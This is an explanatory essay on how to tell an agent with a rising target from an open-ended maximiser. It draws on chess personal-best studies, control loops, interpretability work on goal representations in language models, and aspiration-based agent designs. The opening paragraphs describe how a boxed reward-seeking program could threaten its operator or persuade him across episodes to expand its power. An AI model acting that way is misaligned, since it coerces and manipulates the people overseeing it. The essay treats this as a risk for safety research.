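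Given all this, Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the program eventually settles on harmless accounts for good approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe. For the period before that, they have only an informal argument that the program would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The program would also need far too much computation to run. And because its goal doesn't cover the outside world, nothing in that goal would rule out threatening the operator with damage there. Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious concern but not an extremely dangerous one, since the operator could make the threat empty by doing nothing after leaving the room.

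The sealed room would not prevent power-seeking if the program cared about later episodes. The operator leaves and returns between episodes, so what the program says in January can change what it finds in February. A program that cared about its total reward over all episodes could persuade the operator in January to sign the lease next door.

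## How to tell a rising target from open-ended maximisation

A warehouse owner sees from five years of records that the stock rose by ten crates a month. The manager may have a target that rises by ten crates each month, or may want as many crates as possible but can get only ten more a month. The monthly totals are the same in both cases, so the owner needs other evidence to tell which is true.

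A manager with a target eases off after reaching it. If the target is ten crates and finding them takes three days, the manager stops looking on the third day and starts again when the target rises. A maximiser working at the same rate would keep looking and find a hundred by the end of the month.

A maximiser also stops when getting the next crate takes more effort than the crate is worth, so stopping doesn't prove that there is a target. Suppose each crate is worth 1 point to the maximiser and getting the nth crate takes n/100 points of effort. The maximiser stops at 100 crates, as does a manager with a target of 100. If the owner buys a forklift that halves the effort, the maximiser goes on to 200 crates, but the manager still stops at 100.

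An agent may also keep going because it has misread its target. In *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark in which language models set up physics simulations, some models reached the required accuracy early and then kept looking for the best possible solution, even though their instructions warned that every attempt adds to the cost. A maximiser would do the same, but the experts who read the models' reasoning concluded that the models kept going because they had misunderstood the instructions.

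### Personal bests in chess

Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, studied people with a rising target, using 133 million online chess games by about 70,000 players. A player's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss, by 8 points in a typical game between equals. The site also shows each player's best rating so far, which can only rise. Players are usually well below their best, by a median of 118 points, but the data still include 284,000 new personal bests.

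Anderson and Green compared players who had just won but were still slightly short of their personal best with players whose win had just taken them past it. About 22% of the first group quit, meaning they didn't play again within an hour. Setting a new personal best raised the quitting rate by 4.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 20%. Among players who quit, the median break was 816 minutes for those one point past their best, compared with 752 minutes for those one point short of it.

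Players also seem to try harder when a personal best is within reach. High ratings are partly luck, so as a player's rating climbs, they usually do slightly worse than it predicts. This decline stopped close to the personal best, where players won about 1 percentage point more often than the trend implied. Anderson and Green can't observe effort directly, and they point out that the improvement could have other causes, such as players getting help from a computer or choosing overrated opponents.

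Someone who only wanted the highest possible rating would have no reason to treat one number differently from the next. But about three quarters of the players who set a new record played again within the hour, and they played about as well as players just short of a record. Anderson and Green think they were "likely in pursuit of another" record.

The model in the same paper allows a different explanation. In it, every rating point is worth the same, and being above the old record adds a fixed bonus. A player just below the record can gain the bonus by winning the next game, and a player just above it can forfeit the bonus by losing. The player therefore tries equally hard on both sides of the record, whether or not they have another record in mind.

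The bonus does affect whether to play at all. If it is worth 2 points and the players are evenly matched, the next game changes the bonus by an average of +1 just below the record and −1 just above it. Someone who only mildly enjoys chess therefore plays when just below the record but quits when just above it, to protect the gain, even though they would still welcome more points. Easing off at a target is weaker evidence of a bounded goal than it first appears, because an agent with no upper limit to its wants can do it too.

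The extra quitting suggests that the target takes some time to move. If the new rating immediately replaced the old record in the player's mind, the player would again be one win short of a bonus and as keen to play as before. Breaking a record less than 20 games old had a smaller effect, raising quitting by only 2 percentage points. This may be because a new record needs time to become a target, but people who break several in quick succession could also differ from other players.

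*Personal bests and gender* (González-Díaz, Palacios-Huerta and Abuín, 2024) covers 22 million official games by more than 250,000 players. It found that men and women behave very differently around their personal bests, in how well they play and whether they keep playing. An average over all players may therefore combine people who rest after reaching a record with people who hardly react to it.

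### Pushing a quantity past its target

The owner can also interfere with the stock and see whether the manager undoes the change. Powers and colleagues demonstrate this test on a computer. A ball on the screen drifts sideways, changes shape and tilts, and these three changes are unrelated to one another. A person moves a slider that affects all three equally, and tries to hold one of them steady for a minute. The program then works out which one the person chose, and Powers and colleagues report that it is almost never wrong.

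The program uses correlations. If the person is controlling the ball's position, their slider movements cancel the disturbance to it. Those movements don't cancel the disturbances to the shape or the tilt, so they affect both in full. With three disturbances of the same size and perfect control, the slider has a correlation of about 0.71 with the shape and with the tilt, and the position doesn't change at all. An observer who looked for the quantity that varied most closely with the person's actions would wrongly pick the shape or the tilt.

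The thermostat's equation also predicts how strongly a control loop resists disturbances. With a loop gain of 9, sunshine that would warm an unheated room by 10 degrees warms the controlled room by only 1, because the heater cuts back. If someone has left the heater on full to make the room as hot as possible, the sunshine adds all 10 degrees.

In the warehouse, the owner could leave 50 extra crates in January, when the manager already has 100. What happens next depends on the goal:

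| The manager wants | The extra crates | Next order |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | Removes them | When the stock falls below 100 |
| At least 100 | Keeps them | When the stock falls below 100 |
| At least 100, and ten more each month | Keeps them | In July, when the target reaches 160 |
| Ten more each month than the last month's stock | Keeps them | In February |
| As many as possible | Keeps them | At once |

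After a gift of 50 crates, a manager whose target rises on a schedule places no orders for five months, which a maximiser would never do. But if the target follows results, the gift raises it to 160, and the manager orders ten crates in February, as they would have without the gift. An owner who checks the books once a month can't tell this manager from a maximiser that gets ten crates a month.

An agent may also fail to resist a push because it lacks the means. A thermostat connected only to a heater can't cool a room that is too warm, and a manager with no way to dispose of extra crates has to keep them. The owner should check whether an agent could reverse the push before concluding that it doesn't want to.

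### Changing the stored target

If a computer program manages the warehouse, the owner may be able to find the target in its memory and change it. Say the program has 150 crates and a target of 150, which goes up by ten each month, and the owner changes the target to 120. If the program works to that number, it stops ordering until the target passes 150 again, four months later. If the orders continue, the number is only a record of progress. Orders would also continue if the number were a policy-gradient baseline, since the baseline doesn't affect which action the program learns to take.

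This test also works on a stalled agent, which otherwise makes the same choices as a maximiser. If the owner lowers the agent's target below what it can achieve, the agent begins to accept plans that a maximiser would reject.

A target that updates at once is harder to test. If the program sets its target at ten above the present stock at every decision, it overwrites the owner's number before using it. To test it, the owner would have to replace the line that sets the target with a fixed number. With the target fixed at 160, the program stops at 160. A pure maximiser has no such line to replace. But while the line remains, the program never stops ordering and places the same orders as a maximiser that buys ten crates at a time, so its target protects only an owner who can edit the code.

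Whether someone appears to stop as soon as they reach a target depends partly on how often an observer checks. A manager who finishes a month's work in three days and rests for the other 27 looks busy in records that list only monthly totals. Anderson and Green would have missed much of the quitting if they had counted only the games each player played in a year.

### Looking for a reference level inside a trained network

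A trained neural network has no line of code that sets a target, so researchers have to look for any reference level in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. To count as a reference level, some of these numbers must represent the level the network aims for, separately from the level it has reached, and later steps must compare the two. Changing only the numbers that represent the target level should make the network stop at a different level. For a ratchet, the network must also raise the target level after a success.

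Language models that break text into lines make a similar comparison. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that represents the width of the line and the number of characters written so far. Several of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text, compare the two to estimate how many characters remain. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, and together they give a finer estimate than any one of them could.

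*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that erasing the character count from an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B made line breaks much less accurate at every width tested. So the model uses the count. However, this experiment tests the represented current level, and a target needs a separate test.

It isn't always obvious whether an edit has changed the model's count or its target. Suppose the line width is 80 and the model has written 40 characters. Changing the represented count to 60 should end the line 20 characters early, and so should changing the represented width to 60, because the line break depends only on the difference between them. Similarly, a thermostat whose sensor reads two degrees too low heats the room as much as one set two degrees higher. To tell which signal an edit changed, the researcher needs to locate the two separately.

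Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, managed this with a model that writes computer code. They gave it short lists of tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. In one experiment, the tasks were A, B and D, and the model had finished A and B, so D was next. The researchers then altered the information that a group of 250 attention heads received from the list, so that it corresponded to A, B and C instead. The model then wrote the code for C about 94% of the time.

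In another experiment they left the list alone. The model had done only A, so B was next, but they replaced the signal the heads use to search the list with one from a run in which A and B were both finished. The model then skipped B and wrote D about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when they did the same with randomly chosen heads.

These results are good evidence that the model represents what it has to do separately from what it has done. The evidence about progress is weaker, and Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the whole mechanism. The order of the tasks also influences what the model does next. A list of tasks differs from a level because the model either finishes an item or doesn't, and the list doesn't grow when the model succeeds.

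Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the goal in its instructions and comparing it with the text so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. If agents built on such models work the same way, a rising target may be written in plain text, for instance as "next month: 110" in the agent's notes. Someone could then read and change it without looking inside the network. An agent that inferred a higher target from its past results, without writing it down, would be harder to check.

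A failed edit doesn't show that a network has no target. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that a smaller group of 122 heads was enough to carry the goal, yet the model still did most tasks when they cut those heads off from the text, because other heads carried the goal instead. It failed much more often when they cut off the full group of 250. Such redundancy could explain a negative result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). The researchers took activations from runs in which the agent or its goal was in a different place, and inserted them into GPT-OSS-20B one layer at a time. The model's next action didn't change in any of 456 attempts, perhaps because the other layers kept the original information.

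An edit that successfully changes a model's answer can also mislead. Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that in two language models, the steering that worked was 77 and 26 times as large as the change that normally occurs between the two tasks. Replacing the activation at that layer with the natural one had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it in all the remaining layers. Steering had changed the answer without recreating the state the model usually computes it from. The paper concludes that an edit changes a state only if a later step uses the new value as that state.

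For a target, this means testing an edit at more than one level. If an edit changes the target from 100 crates to 60, the agent should stop at 60 and start again if someone removes crates until only 50 are left. If the edit has only made the agent more inclined to stop, it will do nothing at 50.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes nearer to this standard with a game-playing program. The researchers could make the program take a longer path, or push a box along a longer route, by editing its internal plan. The edits affected its behaviour over whole episodes, but its goal was still to finish the level. A comparable experiment on a ratchet would have to read the network's reference level before and after a success, then restore the old level to see whether the network rests.

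### Language models with a fixed set point

A quantity can rise past its target while the target stays the same, which makes it hard to interpret the tests in which language models began to ignore their targets. In *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had to keep a level near a fixed target for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to consume, which raised the level, and then the level changed by a random amount between −5 and +3. The random change averages −1, so consuming about one unit a step keeps the level steady.

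The model received no penalty while the level stayed within 10 of the target. Outside this band, the penalty was ten times the distance from the target. The model also earned a point for each unit it consumed, so it could gain a few points by keeping the level near the top of the band, but not by going much further. A model that consumed 10 units at every step would be about 180 above its target after 20 steps, earning 10 points a step and losing about 1,800. A runaway model of this kind therefore behaves as if only consumption counted, rather than maximising its total score.

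The model can consume nothing, but it can't consume less than nothing. If the level is 30 above the target, the best it can do is wait about 20 steps for the level to drift back into the band. A high level may therefore be left over from an old mistake that the model is already correcting. The amount it consumes at different levels is more informative:

| What the model is doing | 20 below the set target | 20 above | 100 above |
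|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the set target | Consumes | Waits | Waits |
| Keeping to a target 50 higher | Consumes | Consumes | Waits |
| Maximising consumption | Consumes | Consumes | Consumes |
| Repeating its earlier actions | Same amount as before | Same amount as before | Same amount as before |

The last two rows can look identical if the model's earlier actions were large. An experimenter could separate them by changing the history of actions that the model sees. A maximiser would keep consuming as much as it could, while a model that repeats itself would copy the new history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that some of the runaway behaviour is this kind of repetition.

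When both models had a single level to control, they could wait and do nothing, so they were able to stop at a target. They had trouble doing so with two independent levels at once. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures partly by reading the logs step by step, and the set target stayed the same throughout. A reader can tell from such logs that a model has stopped respecting the set target, but not always whether it has adopted a higher one.

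In one of the patterns, consumption grew from step to step. A maximiser free to choose any amount has no obvious reason to start small and work up. Rising consumption would fit a ratchet, where the target at each step is to consume more than last time, or a model that is continuing a rising series of numbers in its context. Both models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

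### Targets supplied as an input

Designers don't have to work out which kind of goal an agent has if they build it around an explicit target. Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues have worked on such designs, which they call aspiration-based. The agent receives a two-sided target number and acts so that the *expected* result equals it. The designers write the rule for choosing actions themselves instead of leaving it to training, so they know where the target enters the rule and how the agent uses it.

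In one example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can stay at home and get none, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there in time only two times out of three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The agent first works out the lowest and highest average number of apples it can get from each action, which is 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for public transport. If its target is an average of 5, it can walk and then buy six apples with a probability of two thirds and three with a probability of one third.

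An agent can meet a target average and still cause disaster. Heitzig and colleagues imagine an agent that must restore the pre-industrial climate and measures success by the average global temperature. It could get the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They therefore design the agent to favour less extreme actions. Since many plans usually meet the target, the agent can also choose among them by other criteria, such as how much they would change the world.

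That choice narrows as the target approaches the highest average the agent can achieve. An agent that wants three apples could walk and buy three, take public transport and buy three or six with equal probability, or toss a coin to decide whether to stay at home or walk and buy six. If it wants six, its only plan is to walk and buy six, which is also what a maximiser would do. It cannot reach a target of seven, and the method guarantees success only for targets within the agent's range.

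So even in this design, an observer can't tell a target from maximisation by behaviour at the top of the range, but anyone can read the target and lower it. The agent does one task at a time and stays inactive until it gets the next. If its target rises after every success, the person or program that supplies the target is applying a rule that raises it, and an inspector would have to check that rule for a limit.
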